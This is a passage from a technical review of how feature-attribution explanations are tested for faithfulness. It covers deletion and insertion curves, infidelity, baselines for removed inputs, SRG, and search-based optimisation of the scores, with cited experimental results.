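| 2 | 0.43, 0.33, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.0200 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | Any that sum to 0.9 | 0.0400 | 0 |

Occlusion is perfect for single removals and gets steadily worse as the groups grow. Shapley values match it on pairs and do better on larger groups. By correlation, occlusion is slightly better on single removals (1.00 against 0.99) but already slightly worse on pairs (0.94 against 0.95).

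The choice can affect rejected loan applicants. Lenders in the United States must tell them the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to pick those reasons. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit utilisation add 4 to the model's default score only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

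Scores based on single changes would rank utilisation first. They fail in the opposite case, where either of two factors alone triggers a penalty, because both factors then score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how such a lender should treat interactions. A faithfulness measure probably cannot settle this, since each rule is perfectly faithful under its own perturbations.

For images, the shape of the groups matters as well as their size. Yeh and colleagues remove random squares rather than scattered pixels. They argue that removing scattered pixels destroys very little information, because the surrounding pixels still show what was there. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) compared single pixels with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels in sensitivity-n tests of two ImageNet classifiers. With single pixels, every attribution method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale, so the test barely separated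 them. Scores rose to about 30% of the scale when tiles were used.

Sampling is another reason to use larger units. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a hundred random groups are a tiny sample of the possible ones. Bhatt and colleagues warn that such a sample may give an inaccurate estimate. Gevaert and colleagues therefore remove random sets of segments, which are regions of similar neighbouring pixels found by an algorithm, and report a clearer signal on large images. However, a test that removes only whole regions cannot show whether the scores within a region are right.

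### Experiments

Ancona and colleagues tested their suspicion about occlusion on classifiers of handwritten digits, small photographs, ImageNet photographs and film reviews. They drew 100 random groups for each group size, from one feature up to about 80% of the input, and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs from each dataset. Occlusion was best for the smallest groups, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew, and integrated gradients was better for large groups. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods scored close to the maximum at almost every size, as expected if the network adds up the effects of separate words. On the large ImageNet network, the gradient-based methods were poor even at predicting whether a removal would raise or lower the output.

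Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity on 50 images per dataset, with 1,000 random perturbations for each image. The table below shows the results for removing squares from the images. The last row shows the least-squares solution for the same perturbations.

| Attribution | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
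| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not reported |
| Fitted to square removal | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Infidelity is in squared units of each model's output, so values can't be compared across columns. The last row has the lowest infidelity in every column, as expected, because its attribution is chosen to minimise infidelity. When Yeh and colleagues switched to the perturbations that define Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity instead. They left SHAP out of the ImageNet column because it produced only noise on images of that size.

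A small study gives more independent support. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one classifier that relied on the image and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half each classifier was using.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
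| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Fitted to minimise infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

People guessed better with explanations that had lower infidelity, but they did no better than chance with three of the four explanations, so the pattern comes mostly from the last row. The perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the picture, which was the same distinction people had to make. The result is therefore good evidence that infidelity is useful when the perturbations match the question, but weak evidence that it is useful in general.

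Infidelity also depends on the model. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to cause an error. The infidelity of gradient times input was 2.42 on the first and 0.36 on the second. They argue that such training makes the model's response smoother and therefore easier to describe with one score per feature. Low infidelity can thus reflect a simple model as much as a good attribution, just as with the AOPC.

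### Max-sensitivity

Despite its name, max-sensitivity has little to do with sensitivity-n. It measures the stability of an explanation, by the largest change in the attribution when the input moves slightly:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$$

The tester makes a small change to the input, recomputes the attribution and compares the two attributions. Yeh and colleagues estimated the largest difference from 50 random copies of the image, with no pixel changed by more than 0.1. The measure doesn't depend on whether the scores match the model's output, so a method that returns the same heatmap for every image gets a perfect result.

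Perfect stability is also undesirable, because a faithful attribution should change if the model's behaviour changes sharply near an input. Bhatt and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing an input only with neighbours for which the model gives the same output. They also define an average version, which is less affected by one extreme neighbour.

Even so, an unstable attribution is sometimes unfaithful. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two numbers with the value 16 at (20, 11.9) and 16.1 at (20, 12.1). Its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. The first gradient implies that the second number has no effect, but raising it from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives roughly (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this increase.

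SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input. On handwritten digits, it reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. With more smoothing, max-sensitivity kept falling but infidelity began to rise again, as the heatmap came to depend less on the particular image.

### Random perturbations and unfamiliar inputs

Choosing groups at random does not make the masked inputs any more realistic. Averaging over many groups reduces sampling error, but not a bias that all the masked inputs share. Suppose the four-input model's output fell by an extra 0.1 whenever any input was missing. Single removals would then lower the output by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and exactly those scores would have the best infidelity, even though 0.1 of each score would come from the model's reaction to the masking.

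If the holes cause the same extra drop for every group, they do not change the correlation at a fixed group size. This advantage is real but narrow, because the correlation can change if the model reacts more strongly to holes in some places than in others.

Some of these tests also damage inputs more than a typical deletion test does. Samek and colleagues stopped their deletion curves after 15.7% of the image, whereas Ancona and colleagues zeroed up to about 80% of the features. Integrated gradients did well in that upper range, so part of its advantage comes from images missing most of their pixels. A variant of infidelity called the noisy baseline replaces the whole image. It sets $I = x - z$, where $z$ is a blank image with random noise added, so the perturbed input $x - I$ is just $z$. The model is therefore run only on the original image and noisy blanks, with no partly masked images.

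Adding a little noise to features instead of removing them keeps the input much closer to the original. The prediction gap on important features, one of the measures in Shanklin and colleagues' comparison, adds random noise to the top-ranked features and records how much the output changes. The altered inputs usually remain near ones the model handles well, but adversarial perturbations show that even a small change can cause abnormal behaviour.

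The drawback of small noise is that it reveals only the model's local slope. As the noise shrinks, the attribution with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient, so the test ignores inputs that matter to the output but have zero gradient. For $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the test gives a score of zero a perfect result and penalises any other score, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

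## What replaces a removed input

Most models cannot run on an incomplete input. A network built for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels multiplies the value at every position by learned weights, so every position must hold a number. The tester therefore has to overwrite a pixel to remove it. *A matter of attitude* (2023) points out that any replacement value will still affect the network's calculations. A deletion test thus measures the effect of replacing one value with another, and the result can depend on the replacement as much as on the original.

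### Simple replacements

| Replacement | What it keeps | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed colour, such as black or the mean | The outline of the removed region | A flat patch with sharp edges |
| Blur | Coarse colours and shapes | An out-of-focus patch in a sharp picture |
| Random noise | The outline | Fine texture that photographs rarely contain |
| Pixels from another training image | The outline | Evidence for whatever the other image shows |

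Pihlgren and Främling (2024) report in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that the most common choice for images is to fill with a solid colour. The colour's value is often zero, but this isn't always black, because many image networks first subtract the average colour of their training images. Zero then stands for that average, a dull grey. The explanation toolbox Xplique uses 0.0 as its default baseline, according to DEEL-AI's documentation page *Deletion*, so the same default can turn pixels black for one network and grey for another. *A matter of attitude* avoids the ambiguity by reporting separate curves for black and white.

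In tabular data, zero may be an impossible value, as it is for a patient's blood pressure. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables rarely offer a neutral reference point, so the choice between zero, the mean and the median can change the attribution. The mean can also be a value that no row has, as in a column that contains only yes or no. Drawing values from real rows avoids this, but the tester must then decide whether those values should fit the remaining features.

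Replacing an input with its mean is not equivalent to averaging the model's output over values from real rows. A linear model's average output over many rows equals its output for the average row, but this is generally not true of other models. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) computed Shapley values for six kinds of patient data using each method as the reference point, and the values differed when the model filled in missing data with means.

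A patch from another photograph looks realistic by itself but doesn't match its surroundings. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that such patches sharply lowered an image classifier's confidence in the original class. They suggest the conflicting content kept the classifier from using the rest of the original image.

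Blur has the opposite drawback, because it can leave too much information about the removed region. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for the smallest part of a picture that preserves a network's response. For a photograph of a spaniel, the network gave the right class a probability of 0.34 when the rest of the picture was grey and 0.93 when it was heavily blurred. For a coucal (a bird), the figures were 0.26 and 1.00. The search used a blurred background, which favours blur in this comparison, but the gap still shows how much information a network can get from a blurred region.

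### Omitting the input

Some models allow an input to be omitted rather than replaced. When a decision tree splits on a missing feature, the tester can follow both branches and average the results, weighting each branch by the number of training examples that took it. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a list of tokens. The tester can drop some tokens from the list or use attention masking to stop the other tokens from attending to them.

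*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares attention masking with three solid fills on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The table gives the deletion scores under each replacement for a random order and for the best attribution method. Lower scores are better.

| Replacement | Random order | Best method | Difference |
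|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

When black patches replaced the removed input, the best method's score barely differed from chance. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans, and all the scores with black patches were just above one third. A three-class model that gave the same output for every scan would average exactly one third across the classes, so the first black patches had probably almost stopped the model from responding to the rest of the scan.

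Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout came first and second under all four replacements that Poolpol and colleagues tested, and the differences between the two methods were within the margin of error. The replacement mainly affected whether the test could separate good methods from bad ones. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Omitting patches is not guaranteed to be neutral either, since a transformer that always had every patch in training may respond oddly when some are missing.

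### Replacements that act as evidence

Suppose a tester blackens patches in a photograph of a black cat on a pale sofa. Blackening the cat's flank barely changes the image, so the flank seems unimportant even if the classifier relies on it. A black patch on the sofa may look like more fur and raise the probability of "cat". White patches would instead make the flank seem important and the sofa unimportant.

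In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave a standard ImageNet network images that each contained only a baseline, and the network confidently assigned most of them to a class. A tester who fills a photograph with one of these baselines therefore adds evidence for that class while removing evidence for the original one.

Shapes, like colours, can mislead the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if an oval region of pixels is inserted onto a plain canvas, the classifier may call it a balloon, possibly a printed one, whatever the pixels show.

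Their insertion test therefore starts from a blurred copy of the image, to avoid the sharp outline that an inserted region would have against a plain background. For deletion, they fill the removed region with a constant. Blurring a small patch would often remove too little, because a good classifier can reconstruct the patch from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains.

Each choice makes sense for its own test. However, Petsiuk and colleagues also justify the blurred canvas by the higher insertion scores it gave every method. Higher scores are weak evidence of a better test, since the blurred canvas may raise them simply by showing the classifier much of the object from the start.

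### How a baseline can reverse the correct order

A linear model makes the effect of the baseline easy to calculate. If the output is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, replacing feature $i$ with a baseline value $b_i$ lowers the output by

$$\Delta_i = w_i(x_i - b_i)$$

Let $w = (3, 1)$ and $x = (0.5, 2)$, so the output starts at 3.5. The table compares two baselines. The last two columns give the deletion score for each possible order.

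| Baseline | Drop for feature 1 | Drop for feature 2 | Score, feature 1 first | Score, feature 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | 2 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| (−0.5, 1.8) | 3 | 0.2 | 1.43 | 2.37 |

The correct order starts with feature 2 under the zero baseline and with feature 1 under the other. A linear model follows the same rule everywhere, so strange inputs don't cause this reversal. The order changes because the two baselines set up different comparisons. If −0.5 and 1.8 were the average values in the data, the second row would show that feature 2 contributes little to making this input different from an average one. The first row would still be correct about the difference from zero.

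Sarpong and Commey give a similar example for the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature a score of ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but scores them 0 and 1 with a baseline of (1, 0), because the first feature already equals its baseline value.

Picard and colleagues use linear models to show that the baseline can determine which attribution method scores best. Removing a feature affects every later point on the deletion curve, so the deletion score is lowest when the features that cause the largest drops are removed first. The first of their two propositions covers a zero baseline, where removing feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_ix_i$. On a linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank features by this quantity, so all four are optimal.

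The second concerns a replacement that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. According to the proposition, the optimal methods are then gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, which both rank features by their weights $w_i$. The sign is wrong as written, because the random number averages ½ and adding it raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average. The lowest deletion score therefore comes from changing the feature with the smallest weight first.

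The proposition holds if the tester subtracts the noise. In the example above, subtracting it from feature 1 lowers the output by 1.5 and subtracting it from feature 2 lowers the output by 0.5, so feature 1 should be perturbed first, whereas a zero baseline puts feature 2 first. The broader conclusion is still correct despite the error, because the best order under noise depends only on the weights, while the best order under a zero baseline also depends on the input. Noise with a mean of zero would leave a linear model's expected output unchanged, so every order would tie.

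### Rankings of methods on real networks

Picard and colleagues tested 11 baselines on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using 14,000 explanations. The baselines included zero, the mean and median colours, a random colour, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking of attribution methods changed so much from one baseline to another that a researcher could favour a method by choosing the baseline. A vision transformer gave the same result.

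Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested four networks on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers, pairing each network with an attribution method that suited its design. With zero fill, a small vision transformer had a deletion score of 0.211, against 0.432 to 0.525 for the other three. With blur, the order of the network families reversed. Although blur is a gentle replacement in photographs, it may not be gentle in these maps, because each pixel stands for background, a working chip or a defective chip, and blurring creates in-between values that no real map contains.

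Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet50, though less so on the transformer. Picard and colleagues still argue against preferring insertion. They measured how far each masked image was from the training data by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

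The shapes of the curves partly explain the difference. Most of the area under a good deletion curve comes from the first few steps, when the image is nearly whole, whereas a good insertion curve is already high while large parts of the image are still missing. Picard and colleagues suggest that, whatever the baseline, insertion gives a high score to any ranking that quickly makes the image resemble the training data again, and that this keeps the rankings stable. Novello and colleagues had already preferred deletion because insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from the original. The 80% figure is approximate, because there is no definite distance from the training data at which a network's output stops being meaningful.

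Picard and colleagues also looked for a baseline that removes information without making images unlike the training data. They measured removal by the fall in the network's logits, the class scores before they are converted to probabilities. Among the standard baselines, those that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data.

Their alternative is to compute a baseline separately for each network. They search for an image that produces zero activation in the penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores:

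$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\, \bigl\| f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \bigr\|^2$$

An image can be written as a sum of waves. Here $r$ holds their strengths, $\varphi$ holds their phases (how far each wave is shifted), $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns both into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to the penultimate layer. The search changes only the phases and keeps the strengths at their average over the dataset, which makes the result more like a natural image. When the penultimate layer's activations are all zero, the class scores depend only on the last layer's constant terms.

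The resulting images varied greatly across nine networks, so a patch that looks empty to a person or is empty for one network may not be empty for another. In the experiments, this baseline removed information more effectively than the standard baselines and stayed closer to the training data.

The search may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues concede. The low out-of-distribution score is also partly due to how the baseline is constructed, because an all-zero representation can be no further from the training data than the smallest training representation is from zero. Finally, a baseline that is neutral as a whole image may not be neutral as a patch inside a photograph, where its edges and fragments border real content.

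### Scoring the replacement and combining both orders

Blücher and colleagues tried to measure which replacements are reliable. They tested 40 set-ups, combining five replacements, four patch counts from 25 to 5,000 and two versions of ResNet50. The replacements were the mean colour, patches from training images, colours sampled from the image itself, interpolation from surrounding pixels and content from a generative model. On 100 ImageNet images, the set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when the most relevant patches were replaced first, and 23 when the least relevant were replaced first.

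To compute the reliability score R-OMS (reference out-of-model-scope), the tester masks random patches and records the probability of the original class as the masked share grows. The score is the average of these probabilities, which is the area under the deletion curve for a random order. A high score means that the model can still use what remains of the image.

The score depends on the model's training as well as on the replacement. The two ResNet50s had the same architecture, but one was trained on images altered in more elaborate ways. It confidently predicted the right class even when flat patches covered much of the picture, while the standard version did not. A tester therefore cannot tell whether a masked image will confuse a particular model just by looking at the image.

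R-OMS has an important weakness as a measure of reliability. A replacement that changed nothing would get the best possible score, because the model would still predict the original class. A high score can therefore mean either that the replacement is harmless or that it removes nothing. Picard and colleagues describe the same trade-off.

The score is more useful for explaining why the two removal orders disagree. Suppose a harsh replacement gives a random order an area of 0.2. When the most relevant patches go first, a perfect ranking can improve on chance by at most 0.2, because the area cannot fall below zero. When the least relevant go first, it can improve by up to 0.8. For a gentle replacement with a random area of 0.7, these limits are 0.7 and 0.3. An order separates the methods poorly when its limit is low.

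Blücher and colleagues therefore use the familiar difference between the two scores, which they call the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{Del}_{\text{least}} - \text{Del}_{\text{most}}$$

The area for a random order cancels out. With SRG, the 40 set-ups produced only 7 rankings, and these differed only in the order of methods next to each other or near the bottom. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate orders.

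Pihlgren and Främling relied on this stability when they used SRG to compare more than 300 versions of perturbation-based methods, with each image's mean colour as the only replacement in the test. Picard and colleagues, however, computed SRG for 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines and found that the ranking still changed with the baseline. They think the earlier rankings were stable because the tests lacked replacements that remove a lot of information. There are also more chances for methods with close scores to swap ranks among 12 methods than among the handful that Blücher and colleagues ranked.

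The linear model shows that SRG cannot solve the problem in general. Ranking feature 2 first gives an SRG of 0.17 with the zero baseline and −0.93 with the other baseline. Subtracting one curve from the other corrects for a replacement that is harsh or gentle overall, but not for one that changes which feature matters more.

Some recent papers repeat the test with another replacement. Møller and colleagues report insertion minus deletion for two kinds of perturbation. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chose mean colour in advance as the replacement for its main test, then repeated the comparison with blur. Choosing in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever replacement gives the most favourable results, but it does not show that the chosen one is right.

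### Images, sound and brain recordings

The choice of replacement also matters outside photography. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) compared three replacements on images, sound and recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG): zero, interpolation from neighbouring values, and its own method, adversarial information masking (AIM). The method adversarially perturbs a copy of the whole input, strongly enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance. It then removes a feature by replacing its value with the one from the perturbed copy.

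The researchers tested six kinds of feature, such as image regions, EEG channels and sound frequencies over time. The most faithful attribution method was never the same under all three replacements. Some disagreements were tiny. On images, a variant of Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM under AIM by 0.538 to 0.533, while scores varied by about 0.1 across datasets and models. Other disagreements were serious. For sound spectrograms, which show the frequencies present at each moment, SmoothGrad came first under zero fill but scored 0.003 under AIM, against 0.001 for a random order.

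Zero fill also made the image test less discriminating. On average over the steps, removing random regions caused 76% of the accuracy loss that zeroing the whole image would cause, compared with 84% for the best method. Under AIM, the figures were 53% and 73%. In six of the nine image set-ups, zero fill gave negatively correlated rankings for the two removal orders, so methods that did well in one tended to do badly in the other. Across all 48 set-ups, AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30, interpolation in 10 and zero fill in 8.

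Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether a random attribution scored zero on the gap between the two orders. For time windows in EEG, the gap was 0.126 with zero fill and 0.003 with AIM, which they took as a sign that AIM is less biased. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average gap over enough random orders should be close to zero whatever the replacement, as with insertion minus deletion. A large gap may come from using too few random orders, or from an asymmetry in how the test selects features.

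AIM may also favour certain methods. On a linear model, it would move every feature by about the same amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction lowers the score for the correct class. Moving feature $i$ would then lower the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so ranking features by the size of their gradient would be optimal. Methods of this type came first under AIM for four of the six kinds of feature. They may be the most faithful methods for those models, or AIM may change the inputs in the way that suits them best.

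## When the attribution method and the test remove inputs in the same way

Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE compute their scores by removing parts of the input, so they need a removal operator, as does the test that evaluates them. If the method and the test both grey out patches, the method has already measured some of the effects that the test will measure. If the method greys out patches but the test blurs them, a low test score may mean only that blurring and greying have different effects.

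An attribution method can score badly on a deletion test just because the test removes inputs differently. On the linear model used earlier to compare two baselines, occlusion with a baseline of zero measures exactly how the output changes when a feature is set to zero. It gets the best possible deletion score if the test also uses zero, but the worst possible score if the test uses the other baseline, (−0.5, 1.8).

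Removing inputs in the same way for the attribution and the test can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose the contents of three image regions contribute 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 1.0, but a black patch over the third region looks like another object and lowers the output by a further 0.3. Occlusion with black patches then scores the regions 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. If the test also uses black patches, occlusion's ranking gets a deletion score of 0.50, while ranking the regions by their contents gets a worse score of 0.58.

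### Is a match fair?

One view is that a test should remove inputs in the same way as the attribution method. An attribution computed with grey patches, for example, describes the effect of grey patches, so a tester should check it with grey patches. Edin and colleagues deliberately matched their test to five of the eight attribution methods they compared by replacing words with the mask token, which language models use for a hidden word.

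Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), by contrast, argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that researchers should not use a single-word deletion test to decide which of two attribution methods is more faithful. Deleting a word and recording the drop in output is itself an attribution method, called leave-one-out, so they argue that the test measures how similar two attribution methods are.

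To demonstrate this, they compared three methods on a classifier of film-review sentences. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg averages the classifier's output over likely replacements for the word, as predicted by the language model BERT. HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing all the other words with padding, a filler token. Higher is better in every row of the table.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
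|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace the unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. However, Marg's lead in the middle row is small, and the last row changes both which words the tester removes and what replaces them. The claim that the test is another attribution method is strictly true only when one word is removed at a time. These tests changed up to 20% of the words, and leave-one-out doesn't measure the effect of removing several words together.

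An attribution method that removes inputs in the same way as the test is not guaranteed a good score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, deleted words both to compute occlusion scores and to test them. Occlusion scored 0.469 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, slightly below the 0.481 for integrated gradients, which used a baseline of zeros instead of deleting words.

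Blücher and colleagues measured how much using the same replacement in the attribution method and the test affects scores for images. They computed Shapley values with several replacements and scored them by SRG, the gap between the two deletion curves. When the test filled regions by interpolating from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 with interpolation and 0.40 with the mean colour, the worst of the other replacements. LRP, which removes nothing, scored 0.35. Some mismatches had little effect. When the test used the mean colour, Shapley values computed with patches from training images scored only 0.001 below those computed with the mean colour.

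Blücher and colleagues found it reassuring that even the worst mismatch left Shapley values ahead of LRP. But the Shapley values had an advantage, because they scored the same 25 regions that the test removed, whereas the researchers had to average LRP's pixel scores within each region. The lead also nearly disappeared in a test that filled regions with a generative model, which took too much computation to use for calculating Shapley values. When this test removed the most relevant regions first, the gain over a random order was 0.22 for the best version of Shapley values, 0.21 for LRP and 0.20 for Shapley values with the mean colour.

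### Comparing gradient methods with perturbation methods

A tester can match the baseline of integrated gradients to the test's removal operator, but gradient saliency has no baseline to match. If the removal operator defines the question, a low deletion score for gradient saliency means that the model's local slope is a poor guide to the effect of removing features. That is useful to someone who wants to know about removal, but it does not mean that the gradient describes the slope incorrectly.

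If it is unfair for a method to remove inputs in the same way as the test, the comparison supports even less. Occlusion may have beaten the gradient because its scores include the model's reaction to grey patches. This direct advantage disappears if the test uses an operator that none of the methods used, but the new operator may still suit some methods better than others, as it did in the linear models of Picard and colleagues.

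A matched test is reasonable for checking how well a method summarises the effects of one removal operator, for example when comparing LIME with SHAP. To claim that perturbation methods are more faithful than gradient methods, a researcher must show that the perturbation methods still score better when the test removes inputs in a different way.

### Searching for the best score

If a high score makes an explanation good, a researcher could skip attribution methods and search for the features that score best. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this for six text datasets in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Their simplest method, random search, tries random sets of words and keeps the best one. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets and repeatedly tries small changes to each, accepting a change only if it improves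 the score.

The table shows their results on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model judges whether the second follows from the first. All three methods removed words by attention masking and were allowed the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. Scores are in percentage points of the model's confidence, averaged over several numbers of kept or removed words.

| Method | Sufficiency, standard model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, model also trained on masked texts | Comprehensiveness, standard model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, model also trained on masked texts |
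|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |

On the standard model, random search found small sets of words that made the model slightly more confident than the whole text did, while LIME's sets lowered its confidence by 20 points. Both methods removed words in the same way, so the gap must come from how they used their forward passes. LIME fits a linear model to the model's behaviour near the full input, but sufficiency depends on inputs that keep only 5% to 50% of the words. LIME also has to use one ranking for every set size, whereas a search can choose a new set for each.

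Random search is easier on short texts. An SNLI example has about 20 words, so there are only 190 ways to keep two of them, although there are 184,756 ways to keep ten. On a collection of longer medical texts, LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness (47.60 to 42.81), but parallel local search scored higher than both, at 56.31.

Zhou and Shah searched for a complete ranking instead, using beam search on film-review sentences that averaged 19 words. Their measure was again comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for a random ranking. When it kept only one partial ranking at each step, it still scored 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. They concluded that anyone who accepts these measures as the definition of quality has no reason to use LIME.

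### What a score measures after optimisation

The usual objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. A searched set might score well because of accidents in how the model reacts to certain fragments, without identifying what the model relies on in the full text. The SNLI results give some support to this worry. When Hase and colleagues also trained the model on masked texts, random search's sufficiency worsened from −1.54 to 15.38. They suggest that unfamiliar fragments make it easier to find a set that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. They accept optimising the scores for models with this extra training, but not for standard models.

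Zhou and Shah first tested the objection by evaluating the searched rankings on measures that the search had not optimised. Removing words in the searched order changed the classifier's decision after 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. Removing only the top word changed 25.0% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for LIME and 26.4% for occlusion. Occlusion is bound to do well on this measure, because with two classes the word that causes the largest drop is also the one most likely to change the decision.

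They then planted words or sentences that revealed the label in texts with random labels, and retrained classifiers on these texts. A good explanation should rank the planted words highest. With single planted words, the search, LIME and occlusion all found them every time. With whole sentences planted for only one of the two labels, 92% of the search's top-ranked words were planted, against 84% of LIME's. With a different sentence planted for each label, the search's share fell to 67%, below the 72% for LIME and occlusion.

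Zhou and Shah explain the difference by the kind of text that deletion produces. If only positive texts contain a planted sentence, deleting it produces a text that looks negative, but if negative texts have their own planted sentence, deleting the positive one doesn't. The search therefore works best when removing the evidence for one label creates an ordinary example of the other, and real data rarely guarantee this. These results weaken the claim that optimisation ruins the measure, but they don't show that the best score identifies the true evidence.

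In some settings, a selection can score well without containing any evidence. A selector with access to the prediction could encode it by keeping a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Researchers designed EVAL-X to detect such codes by giving the selected words to a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found two simple coding schemes that still achieved optimal scores.

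### Unreadable heatmaps with good scores

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) presents SHAPE, an image attribution method designed to challenge the deletion and insertion scores. Like RISE, SHAPE hides random parts of an image, but it scores each pixel by the average change in output over the masks that hide it, whereas RISE uses the average output over the masks that keep it.

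| Method | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet101 insertion | ResNet101 deletion | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.684 | 0.223 | 0.687 | 0.174 | 0.614 | 0.118 |
| RISE | 0.769 | 0.091 | 0.788 | 0.150 | 0.755 | 0.099 |
| SHAPE | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.844 | 0.088 | 0.731 | 0.101 |

SHAPE scored better than Grad-CAM in all six columns and better than RISE in three, yet most of its heatmaps are scattered blotches that people cannot interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore call these heatmaps adversarial explanations and conclude that the scores are unreliable without human judgement. But a heatmap can be faithful even if people cannot read it. The result shows that good deletion and insertion scores do not guarantee a readable map, but it does not show whether the blotches mark what the networks use.

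SHAPE is also much closer to RISE than it looks. Let $p$ be the probability that a mask keeps a given pixel, $\mu$ the average output over all masks and $R$ the pixel's RISE score. The average output over the masks that hide the pixel is then $(\mu - pR)/(1-p)$. If SHAPE counts the change as a plain drop from the original output $f(x)$, its score is

$$f(x) - \frac{\mu - pR}{1-p} = \Bigl[f(x) - \frac{\mu}{1-p}\Bigr] + \frac{p}{1-p}\,R$$

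The part in square brackets is the same for every pixel, so SHAPE and RISE rank the pixels identically if they use the same masks and enough samples. The blotches may therefore come from the mask settings or from sampling noise, since SHAPE used 6,000 masks that each kept only about a tenth of the image. Both methods also black out pixels, as the usual deletion test does, and this match may partly explain their lead over Grad-CAM.

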